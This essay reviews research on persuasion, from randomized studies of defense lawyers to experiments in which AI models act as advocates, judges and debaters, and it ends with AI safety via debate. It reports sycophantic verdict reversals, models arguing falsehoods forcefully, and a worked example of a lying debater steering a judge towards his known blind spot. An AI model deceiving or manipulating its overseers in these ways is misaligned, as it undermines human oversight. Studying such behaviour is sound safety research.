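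Part of any gap between the best and worst lawyers' raw results is luck. The defenders averaged about 156 cases each. If half of all clients went to jail or prison, equally able lawyers with that many cases would still show a gap of about 10 percentage points between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Luck distorts the estimated effect of experience less, because it tends to cancel out when researchers average over many lawyers. A follow-up paper, *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment* (Abrams and Yoon, 2008), reports that a statistical model of sentence length had twice the explanatory power when it included the lawyer's identity as well as the characteristics of the case and the defendant.

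These lawyers also did much of their work outside trial. Abrams and Yoon cite an estimate that about 90% of criminal cases end in guilty pleas, and they found signs that the defenders' plea bargaining partly explained the differences in sentences. A defender who gets a good plea bargain has persuaded her opponent, the prosecutor, to agree to it and her client to accept it. Her success is weak evidence of how a juror would weigh her closing argument against the prosecution's.

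Shem-Tov's *Make or Buy?* came closer to holding the evidence fixed by comparing codefendants in the same San Francisco cases. He argues that it was close to random which codefendant got a public defender. Public defenders reduced the probability of a prison sentence by 22% and the length of prison sentences by 10%. Codefendants share much of the evidence, but one may have fired the gun while the other drove the car, and a diligent lawyer can find a witness who helps only her own client. Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026) report that other researchers have found that public defenders do better than appointed lawyers, although some of that evidence is only descriptive. Random assignment gives good evidence that a defendant's lawyer affects whether he goes to prison, but how much of that effect comes from persuasion is unknown.

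### Different advocates on the same facts

To measure persuasion alone, a researcher has to give every advocate the same facts and prevent anyone from finding more. Suttle and Lillis (2026) did this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using AI models as both advocates and judges. They wanted to know whether such models are fit to help decide legal cases, or even to decide some themselves.

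Suttle and Lillis took 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The real judges had disagreed on all of them, which the researchers took as evidence that competent lawyers could defend either side. Four AI models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each party from the same summary of the facts. In each trial, a judge model read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, written by different models, and then named the party that should win. The researchers ran about 24,000 trials with 20 judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with more or less time to reason. Every judge saw the same sets of arguments.

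Chance decided which advocate argued for which party. A judge who looked only at the facts and the law would therefore give each advocate about half of the verdicts, however one-sided some of the cases were. Suttle and Lillis call a judge persuadable to the extent that the results depart from this even split. For one pair of advocates, the measure is

pairwise persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials each advocate won and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other 25, pairwise persuadability is 50/200, or 0.25. It runs from 0, when the advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins. To get population persuadability, Suttle and Lillis add up the differences |m₁ − m₂| for all six pairs of advocates and divide by twice the total number of trials. Adding 0.5 to either measure gives the win rate of the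 stronger advocate.

All the judges were persuadable to some extent. The stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% to over 90% of the time. On the log-odds scale, 63% is 0.53 and 90% is 2.20, so with the most persuadable judges, changing the advocate mattered over four times as much as the hypothetical cue in the earlier worked example. The largest gap was usually between OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and its older GPT-4o.

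In these figures, the stronger advocate is the one who won more often with that judge, so even a judge who decided by coin toss would seem slightly persuadable. With about 100 trials for each pair, such a judge would have a population persuadability of about 0.04. The lowest value Suttle and Lillis found was 0.08, which is clearly more than chance would produce.

Because the advocates could not pick their cases or investigate the facts, the differences must come from the arguments they wrote. Those arguments reflect both their choice of legal points and their style, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of style.

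### Is a persuadable judge a misled judge?

One could defend these judges by saying that judges are supposed to respond to better arguments. Suttle and Lillis agree up to a point. They think a judge who never changes his mind is a bad judge, and so is one who always agrees with the most convincing advocate. On a hard question, a good advocate may notice a rule or a consequence that the judge would have missed, which should make the judge more inclined to find for her client.

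In one of several tests of whether the judges responded to legal content, an advocate model argued against a copy of itself, and only one copy had read a summary of the arguments from the real case. If the judges did respond to content, that copy should win more often. It did in all eight combinations of two advocates and four judges, with win rates from 51% to 68%, although only the largest advantage was statistically significant on its own. The advantage was greater for GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, which had more to gain from good points supplied by others. Content therefore mattered to some extent, but the advantages were small enough that style may have mattered too.

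Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same party was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, barely more than the 90 expected from guessing. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the AI judges in effect did. Neither rated GPT-4o's lowest, although the AI judges consistently found them the least persuasive. The AI judges seem to have responded to something that the graduates did not value. With only two graduates, who often disagreed, it is unclear whether that was a subtle legal merit or a quirk of AI models.

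The number of separate points in an argument had a small effect that differed between judges. Some set-ups, including all four that used the Qwen models, favoured the advocate who made more points, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer.

Suttle and Lillis also ran a cleaner test, using a change that should not affect the verdict. They reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order, and the verdict changed in 11% to 58% of the trials, depending on the judge. In a one-sided test, each judge first decided the case without arguments, then again after reading only GPT-5.1's argument for the party it had ruled against. The next table compares four of the judges.

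| Judge | Population persuadability | Verdicts that changed with the order | Verdicts that changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.108 | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 0.103 | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 0.185 | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.089 | 58% | 82% |

A low persuadability score can reflect either independence or incompetence, and researchers need further tests to tell which. GPT-5-nano, a small model, has the lowest score, but it changed its verdict with the order of the arguments slightly more often than random guessing would, and it gave in to most one-sided arguments. Suttle and Lillis conclude that such a judge is hard to persuade only because it cannot tell which of two opposing arguments is better. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have similar scores, but they mostly kept to their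 own view of the case when they heard only one side.

In another version of the one-sided test, the judge saw its own earlier decision and then received the opposing argument as a reply from the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 55% of these trials, compared with 11% when it read the argument without being reminded of its decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with the person they are talking to. When two advocates disagree, the judge has no single view to agree with, so the presence of an opponent helps judges with this weakness, apart from any effect of the opponent's arguments.

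None of these tests shows whether better advocates led the judges to worse decisions, because the cases had no agreed answer. In cases with a correct answer, a judge who usually sides with the stronger advocate can be only so accurate. Suppose each advocate argues the correct side half the time and the stronger one wins 71% of the verdicts. The most accurate judge with that record would side with her in every case where she was right and in 42% of the cases where she was wrong, so he would be right 79% of the time. If she won 90% of the verdicts, his maximum accuracy would fall to 60%. How close a real judge comes to the maximum depends on whether skill helps the true side more than the false side.

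### A forceful falsehood against a neutral truth

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, took questions with known answers from TruthfulQA, which is designed to draw out common misconceptions, such as the belief that sharks can't get cancer. One copy of an AI model explained the correct answer, a second defended a wrong one, and a third judged which was right and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Each side spoke once, in random order, and neither could respond to the other. They tested five small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour).

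Agarwal and Khanna told the truthful model to be objective and concise and to avoid persuasive techniques. They told the model defending the false answer to argue forcefully and emotionally, and to admit no doubt or opposing evidence. One question, for example, was about a historic Spanish football club that plays in white and black. The correct answer was Real Union, but the false advocate answered "Real Madrid!!"

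The share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer is the persuasion override rate. Agarwal and Khanna also calculated a version that counts confident mistakes more heavily:

confidence-weighted override rate = total confidence in wrong verdicts / total confidence in all verdicts

Suppose a judge picks the false answer on three of ten questions, with a confidence of 0.8 each time, and the true answer on the other seven, with a confidence of 0.5. The plain rate of false answers is 30%, and the rate weighted by confidence is 2.4/(2.4 + 3.5), or 41%. To measure confidence, Agarwal and Khanna multiplied the judge's rating, rescaled to a maximum of 1, by the probability the model computed for its chosen answer.

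Agarwal and Khanna conclude that even small models could argue for a falsehood well enough that the judge chose it over the true answer, often with confidence. They chart the override rates by model, subject and answer length but give no overall percentage. For most models, the weighted rate was lowest when answers could run to 90 or 120 words. At greater lengths, it rose again for some models and stayed low for others. Surprisingly, most of the models did worse on the questions that were not written to mislead them.

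These results do not show how much the forceful style contributed. A small model gets many TruthfulQA questions wrong on its own, so it may have picked false answers that it would have given anyway. Agarwal and Khanna also gave the forceful style only to the false side, instead of to each side in turn as Liu and colleagues did. The experiment resembles some real disputes, such as one between a cautious scientist and a salesman, but it is weaker evidence about trials and debates, where both advocates try to win.

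### AI models against expert persuaders

Most of these comparisons set lawyers against lawyers or AI models against other models. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, a person or an AI model argued for a British policy position by text message, and the experiments used the same before-and-after ratings as the large 2025 study of political conversations. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person, and a control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

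The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the 56 debaters were world champions. Hackenburg and colleagues let the debaters choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what the AI would have written at any point in their own conversations.

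| Persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved opinions by about 13 or 14 points, and none of the individual people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above 10. Training and selection help, since the debaters shifted opinions nearly twice as much as ordinary survey workers, but the gain from coaching was too small to distinguish from chance. Within each group, the persuaders' true effects varied little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who already knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points at the 25th percentile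 of prior knowledge and 5.4 at the 75th.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and pace. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7). Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. Making the AI slower and briefer changed several things at once, so the experiment does not prove that the claims themselves made it more persuasive. But it shows that the unrestricted AI did not win because each line it wrote was better argued.

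Confident language did not explain the advantage either. The AI used fewer words such as "absolutely" than the human persuaders, though it also hedged less. Accuracy seems to have mattered little to the listeners. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The 2025 study had also linked persuasion to the number of claims.

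In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The conversations therefore affected what participants did with a small amount of their own money, as well as the opinions they reported.

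The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on donations was detectable after four and a half months. The immediate effect matters more for a trial, because jurors usually decide soon after the closing arguments.

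Participants in these experiments heard only one advocate, who was trying to persuade them, and then reported their opinions on policy questions that mostly have no correct answer. The conversations therefore resemble consultancy more than debate. An opponent could have picked out the weakest of the AI's 37 claims, or answered with 37 of their own. The trials with the slower, briefer AI suggest that a word limit for both sides would also have removed much of the AI's advantage in volume.

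## What happens when people judge debates between AI systems

In AI debate, each persuader has an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the procedure in 2018 on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Early tests with human judges gave conflicting results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) reported that judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that AI debaters could help judges in the same arrangement. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews these studies and suggests that debate helps most when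 it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief.

Two recent experiments on public questions recorded what judges believed before the debate, because most people already have opinions on such questions. Judges have little reason to favour one answer when the question is about a text they have never seen.

### Whether debate makes judges more accurate

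Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judgments about COVID-19, a subject on which people disagree strongly. They screened 650 people and selected 68, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. These participants judged whether specific claims were true, for instance that homemade cloth masks filter germs less well than surgical ones, which even someone who trusts masks in general could get wrong. The researchers used 121 claims that experts had already checked against journal articles. They also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

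Participants first gave their own answer. They then either followed a debate between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o or talked to a single copy that argued for an assigned answer, which was correct about half the time. Both procedures lasted three rounds, and in both the models could cite reference sources and participants could ask questions. Participants then answered again.

| Judges' beliefs about COVID-19 | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before consultancy | Correct after consultancy |
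|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, a statistically significant difference. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both judges with mainstream beliefs and sceptics, but consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. As a result, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy for mainstream judges and 4.7 points higher for sceptics (not a significant difference), and Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges benefited most. When a judge had the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges gave in 60% of the time and sceptics 39%.

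The figure for consultancy also depends on how often the consultant is right. The published breakdown implies that judges were correct in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth, and in 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If those rates held, judges would be more accurate with a consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time than they were with debate. Assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time makes sense for studying how to supervise a system that nobody can yet trust, but it does not show that people would do better with two arguing AI systems than with one that is usually right.

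The study covered 448 sessions of each kind, but all of them came from the same 68 people. One person's judgments tend to resemble each other, so the results are less certain than if each session had a different judge.

Carro and colleagues gave each participant only one debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false statement is that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable. Anyone with the false general belief that nobody ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will find the false statement more natural. For each topic, the researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with the true and the false general belief.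 Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each.

Among the 92 people who read a debate, 41.3% chose the true statement beforehand and 57.6% chose it afterwards, a statistically significant rise (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). Another 80 people questioned a single copy of Claude that argued for one of the statements, a setup called consultancy. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a statistically significant change.

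Carro and colleagues conclude from these results that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. However, a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another do not establish that the groups differ. The groups also started 10 points apart. People who guess are right about half the time, so a group of guessers that happened to start at 41% would tend to rise towards 50% when they guessed again, without learning anything.

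Participants' changes of mind show that the debates moved them towards the truth. People who were only guessing would switch answers equally often whether they had started out right or wrong. That is close to what happened in consultancy, where 16 of the 39 people who started out wrong switched to the true statement, and 18 of the 41 who started out right switched away from it. After debate, 19 of the 54 who started out wrong switched to the true statement, but only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched away from it.

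It is less certain that debate did better than consultancy. The published counts allow three direct comparisons, all of them approximate:

| Measure | Debate's lead over consultancy (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 9 | −6 to 24 |
| Change in accuracy | 19 | 2 to 36 |
| Final accuracy if half of each group had started out right | 14 | 0 to 27 |

Comparing final accuracy ignores the debate group's lower starting accuracy, while comparing changes in accuracy counts any drift back towards 50% as a benefit of debate. The last row avoids both problems by applying each group's switching rates to a hypothetical group that starts at 50%, and the resulting difference is borderline statistically significant. The opponent was not the only difference between the groups, because debate judges read a finished exchange while consultancy judges took part in a conversation.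 The result agrees with what Rahman and colleagues found, but on its own it is weak evidence that the opponent caused the difference in accuracy.

People with the false general belief still chose the false statement more often than the true one after a debate, although their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. Accuracy among those with the true general belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was significant on its own. The COVID-19 sceptics started from a better position, since they were already right about 62% of the specific claims before they saw a debate.

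Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes beliefs beyond the statement it is about. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the one after it, which is not significantly better than guessing. The earlier group's final accuracy was similar (57.6%), and the researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from −15 to 13 points, so the experiment could have missed a loss of most of the benefit.

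### Rhetoric on one side only

In both of these experiments, copies of the same model argued under the same rules, so neither side had a lasting advantage in style. Liu and colleagues deliberately created such an advantage. They used four short detective stories with known solutions, including one about a missing football player and another about a missing diamond necklace. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had most often thought guilty.

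Each debater gave an opening account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. Both had the whole story, and the researchers told them not to invent anything. Each of the 369 judges in the final analysis read one debate, without seeing the story, and chose the side they thought was accusing the real culprit. Judges earned a 50-cent bonus for a correct choice.

Four of the 68 debates had no added rhetoric. In the other 64, Liu and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal with one of four kinds of rhetoric. In one, which they call anchoring, the debater kept using the facts from the opening to frame everything that followed. In the other three, the debater spoke at greater length, used professional-sounding jargon, or relied on flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options. The researchers gave the rhetoric to the side accusing the culprit in half of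 these debates and to the side accusing the innocent suspect in the other half.

The debater who spoke first won 66.9% of the verdicts when it used the rhetoric and 49.7% when its opponent did. The rhetoric therefore moved verdicts towards the side that used it by half that gap, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). It contributed 0.37 to the log-odds sum, somewhat less than the 0.5 in the hypothetical example.

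| Rhetoric | Shift towards the side using it (points) | 95% confidence interval | Judges who identified the side | Judges who identified the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 32% | 8% |
| Flawed reasoning | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 24% | 8% |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 28% | 8% |
| Greater length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 35% | 21% |

No single kind of rhetoric had a significant effect. Only about 75 people judged each kind, and the four estimates are too close to rank. The estimate was highest for longer speeches, but these also contained an extra supporting reason, so judges may have been responding partly to content.

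Judges were about equally accurate with and without the rhetoric, deciding correctly in 37 of the 72 plain debates (51%) and 153 of the 297 manipulated ones (52%). As in the earlier hypothetical example, the effect of the cue did not show up in average accuracy. Even in plain debates, the truth had no measurable advantage, probably in part because the innocent suspects chosen looked guilty.

The 8.6 points measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed at least one AI judge. Before showing the debates to people, Liu and colleagues tested them on six AI judges. They kept a manipulated debate only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away from it, compared with their verdicts on the plain version, and they regenerated the rest. A random sample of manipulated debates would probably have moved people less. But a developer who trains AI systems to win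 debates also keeps whatever works on the judge, so the selected debates may be a fair guide to what such training could produce. Liu and colleagues did not train any debaters, and they do not know whether these tactics would emerge by themselves.

The treatment of the opponent is a more serious problem. When the researchers rewrote one side's speeches, they left the other side's speeches unchanged from the plain debate. The opponent was answering an argument that the judge never read, so it could not point out a fallacy or ask what a technical term meant. The debates therefore do not test Liu and colleagues' claim that rhetoric can influence judgments even when the opposing side can respond. The experiment shows that judges are vulnerable to such tactics when nobody answers them, but it does not show how much an alert opponent could counter them.

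The first speaker won 70.8% of the verdicts in plain debates, slightly more than the 66.9% it won in debates with rhetoric, so rhetoric seems to have helped only the second speaker. With just 72 judges, the figure for plain debates could be about 10 points too high or too low, so the difference may be due to chance.

### The effect of speaking order

Liu and colleagues also report a large effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The researchers consider the order balanced because that side spoke first in two of the four stories. But the order never changed within a story, so the comparison is between people who judged the football and necklace stories and people who judged the other two.

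Speaking first may have been an advantage, or the culprit may have been easier to identify in those two stories. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, 72% were right about the missing player and 66% about the necklace, compared with 51% and 29% for the other stories. The six AI judges' verdicts weakly suggest that the first two stories were not easier. In the plain debates, they chose the culprit in only 5 of 12 verdicts on those stories and in 8 of 12 on the others, but the sample is small and AI judges may have their own order preferences. Carro and colleagues prepared every debate in both orders, which separates the effect of speaking order from the difficulty of the story.

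### Whether judges notice the rhetoric

After participants in the detective experiment gave their verdicts, the researchers asked them about biased debating, which they defined as features of style or reasoning that might influence a judge. In the manipulated debates, 55% reported noticing biased debating, compared with 49% in the plain debates, where the researchers had added none. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulated side, and 11% identified the kind of rhetoric.

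Judges who identified the manipulated side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People who notice rhetoric may discount it. However, the judges were questioned after the verdict, and someone who has just rejected a debater's case may be quicker to call that debater biased. The judges who correctly identified the manipulated side were also no more accurate than the rest (52% and 51%). Even if they did discount the rhetoric, this isn't surprising, because the rhetoric was on the truthful side about half the time, and distrusting it in those cases leads to the wrong answer. To benefit from noticing a tactic, a judge has to reassess how strong the argument is without it.

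Judges who had taken part in debates or judged them before were no more accurate than others. People familiar with the kind of rhetoric used in a debate were no less likely to side with the debater who used it. People who said they knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, while those who knew little about them were right 58% of the time. This difference was barely significant, and the researchers made many such comparisons, so it may well be a fluke.

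Judges whose written explanations relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, and Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to this kind of evidence. Much of the difference comes from the necklace story, in which the culprit's heels left marks in a carpet. There, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. But citing the heel marks is nearly the same as naming the culprit, so the explanation may only restate the verdict. In the story about the missing player, judges who cited physical evidence were right 63% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. Relying on physical evidence also didn't protect judges against rhetoric. In manipulated debates, judges who relied on it sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time, compared with 62% for all judges who explained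 their verdicts.

### How debate can help while rhetoric still works

Rahman, Carro and their colleagues tested whether people are more accurate after a debate than before it when both debaters argue in much the same way, whereas Liu and colleagues tested what happens when only one debater uses a persuasive tactic. Debate can make people more accurate on average even if their individual verdicts are still open to influence.

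The log-odds sum can combine the two results, on the untested assumption that rhetoric has the same weight in a debate about COVID-19 as in a detective puzzle. After the COVID-19 debates, judges were right 70.1% of the time, which is 0.85 on the log-odds scale. Rhetoric worth 0.37 would raise accuracy to 77% if it supported the truthful side and lower it to 62% if it supported the false side. That drop would remove most of debate's lead over consultancy, since judges who heard a single consultant were right 60% of the time. This comparison favors consultancy, because a lone consultant could use the same rhetoric unopposed.

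In this calculation, being on the truthful side helps a debater more than twice as much as the rhetoric does. But a debater that has to defend a false answer lacks that advantage, so better rhetoric is one of the few ways it can win more often. If both sides use the rhetoric equally, accuracy returns to 70%.

Judges in the COVID-19 debates could also ask debaters questions, such as what an unfamiliar term meant. Participants in the detective experiment could only read, and they had no way to look up the story to check whether a debater had described a clue fairly. None of these studies varied the judge's freedom to ask questions, so it is unclear how much asking them would reduce the effect of rhetoric.

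### Confidence as a guide to accuracy

Discarding the less confident verdicts helps only if confident judges are right more often, and the three studies had conflicting results on whether they are.

Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a judge's confidence, expressed as a probability, and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Participants scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so adding an opponent made their confidence considerably more realistic. But a judge who was right as often as the debate judges and said 70% every time would have scored 0.21. Judges were overconfident after both procedures, most of all when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

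Carro and colleagues found a similar difference between debate and consultancy. Talking to a single consultant raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. Reading a debate raised it from 58 to 68, and accuracy rose as well. After a debate, highly confident verdicts were also more often correct. In a pool of judges that included some from the researchers' group experiments, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75.0% of those with a confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident, so a supervisor who accepted only those would have to discard the rest.

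In the detective experiment, even the 107 judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale were right less than half the time. In the manipulated debates, each extra point of confidence was associated with 19% higher odds of having chosen the side with the rhetoric, although this result was barely significant (p = .048).

The choice of questions may explain the disagreement. A judge feels sure when one side's case looks much stronger than the other's. Where debates mostly lead people towards the truth, as those of Carro and colleagues did, the stronger-looking case is usually the true one. Liu and colleagues chose innocent suspects who looked guilty, so a judge who found the evidence against them overwhelming would be both confident and wrong. In one story, most of the judges who explained their choice accused the wrong person.

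Judges' confidence before a debate may indicate who has most to gain from it. In the COVID-19 study, people who rated their confidence in their first answer at 40 or below were right 77% of the time after a debate and 56% after consultancy. Among people in this group whose first answer was right, 41% gave it up after consultancy, compared with 12% after a debate. Carro and colleagues also found that less confident judges gained more from debate, but the difference was only about four points and was not statistically significant.

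## When more persuasive advocates lead to truer verdicts, and when they do not

In the COVID-19 and supersonic-flight experiments, two copies of the same model argued against each other. They show how having an opponent affects verdicts at one level of skill, but not whether verdicts would improve if both debaters became much more persuasive. The question matters for AI debate because its proponents want to train debaters to win, and for courts because both sides can hire better lawyers.

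The log-odds sum offers a simple way to state the disagreement. Suppose each unit of the truthful advocate's skill adds t to the truthful side's log-odds of winning, and each unit of the false advocate's skill subtracts f:

log-odds that the truthful side wins = t × truthful advocate's skill − f × false advocate's skill

If both advocates are equally skilled, the truthful side's log-odds equal their skill multiplied by (t − f). The next table uses invented values to show what happens as both advocates improve.

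| Skill of each advocate | Truthful side wins if t = 1 and f = 0.8 | Truthful side wins if t = 0.8 and f = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 73% | 27% |

Better advocates make one of these judges more accurate and the other less accurate. It also matters whether the advocates are equally skilled. Even with t = 1 and f = 0.8, the false side is more likely to win once its advocate is more than 25% more skilful than the truthful one. Researchers disagree about whether t or f is usually larger, and the answer may vary by judge and by question.

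### Why a lie should be easier to refute

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) base their proposal in *AI safety via debate* on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which amounts to saying that t is larger than f. They describe this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that two AI systems trained to beat each other will both end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

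"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a judge who asks two debaters where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point, but she can follow both. The debaters never mention the beaches, the season or almost anything else. However, a strong debater who had a better objection would have used it, so a short exchange between strong debaters is also evidence that the arguments they left out were weaker. The judge learns much less from an exchange between weak debaters, because they may have overlooked the decisive point.

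Irving and colleagues make the same argument mathematically by replacing the person with a simple computer program. A judge working alone can solve only problems it can compute in a reasonable time. If one adviser can give it a solution, it can also settle problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. With two perfect debaters and enough rounds, it can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists believe this class is far larger than the set of problems the judge can settle alone or with one adviser.

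Counting prime numbers shows how a limited judge could do this. Alice says how many primes there are up to a million, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. If Alice's original total was correct, Bob cannot win.

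In the 2018 experiment, a judge program saw only a few pixels of an image of a handwritten digit, and two agents competed to convince it which digit the image showed. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but could not misreport them. Irving and colleagues consider some protection of this kind essential, because debating a coin toss is useless if the judge never sees the result.

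### Steering towards the judge's mistakes

The argument from primes assumes that the judge gets the last step right. Suppose he correctly classifies every number from 1 to 100 except 91, which he thinks is prime although it is 7 × 13. The range contains 25 primes, but Alice claims 26. She gives the correct figure of 15 for the lower half, and Bob correctly objects that the upper half contains 10 primes, not 11. At each further split, Alice puts the extra prime in the part that includes 91. After a few rounds the judge examines 91, calls it prime and rules for Alice. She can win with this lie every time, even though Bob makes no mistakes.

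*What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) describes this danger in general terms. If a judge's errors are systematic, debaters can steer the argument towards his blind spots. Alice's lie would usually fail if the judge's errors were random, because she would not know where to put the extra prime.

One response is to assume that the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions and that nobody knows which ones. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes this assumption in looking for a safer procedure. In the example the share is 1%, but even that doesn't protect an ordinary debate if Alice knows that he is wrong about 91. The people who set up a debate may not know where the judge goes wrong, but a debater that has argued before him thousands of times may have found out.

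Irving took a more cautious view of human judges a year after the original proposal. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), he and Amanda Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A biased judge could reach better verdicts than she would alone if she gives up the bias once a debater points it out, but worse ones if she welcomes whatever confirms it, and the debaters' best strategy would then be to exploit the bias. Irving and Askell suggest that debate may work above some threshold of ability and fail below it, but they call this only an intuition and do not know on which side most people fall. In the formula above, the threshold is the point where t equals f.

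Irving and Askell also tried a few informal debates about theoretical computer science between human experts. In one of them, a layperson who was present throughout decided that the lying expert was the honest one. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert didn't correct the misunderstanding because they never noticed it. The honest expert needed to know what the judge was thinking as well as what was true. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions, which fixed the problem.

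Experiments with unpractised debaters may make debate look safer than it is. Most scientists are used to explaining what they believe and have little experience of building a consistent false account. An honest scientist may therefore beat a lying one but lose to someone who has practised lying.

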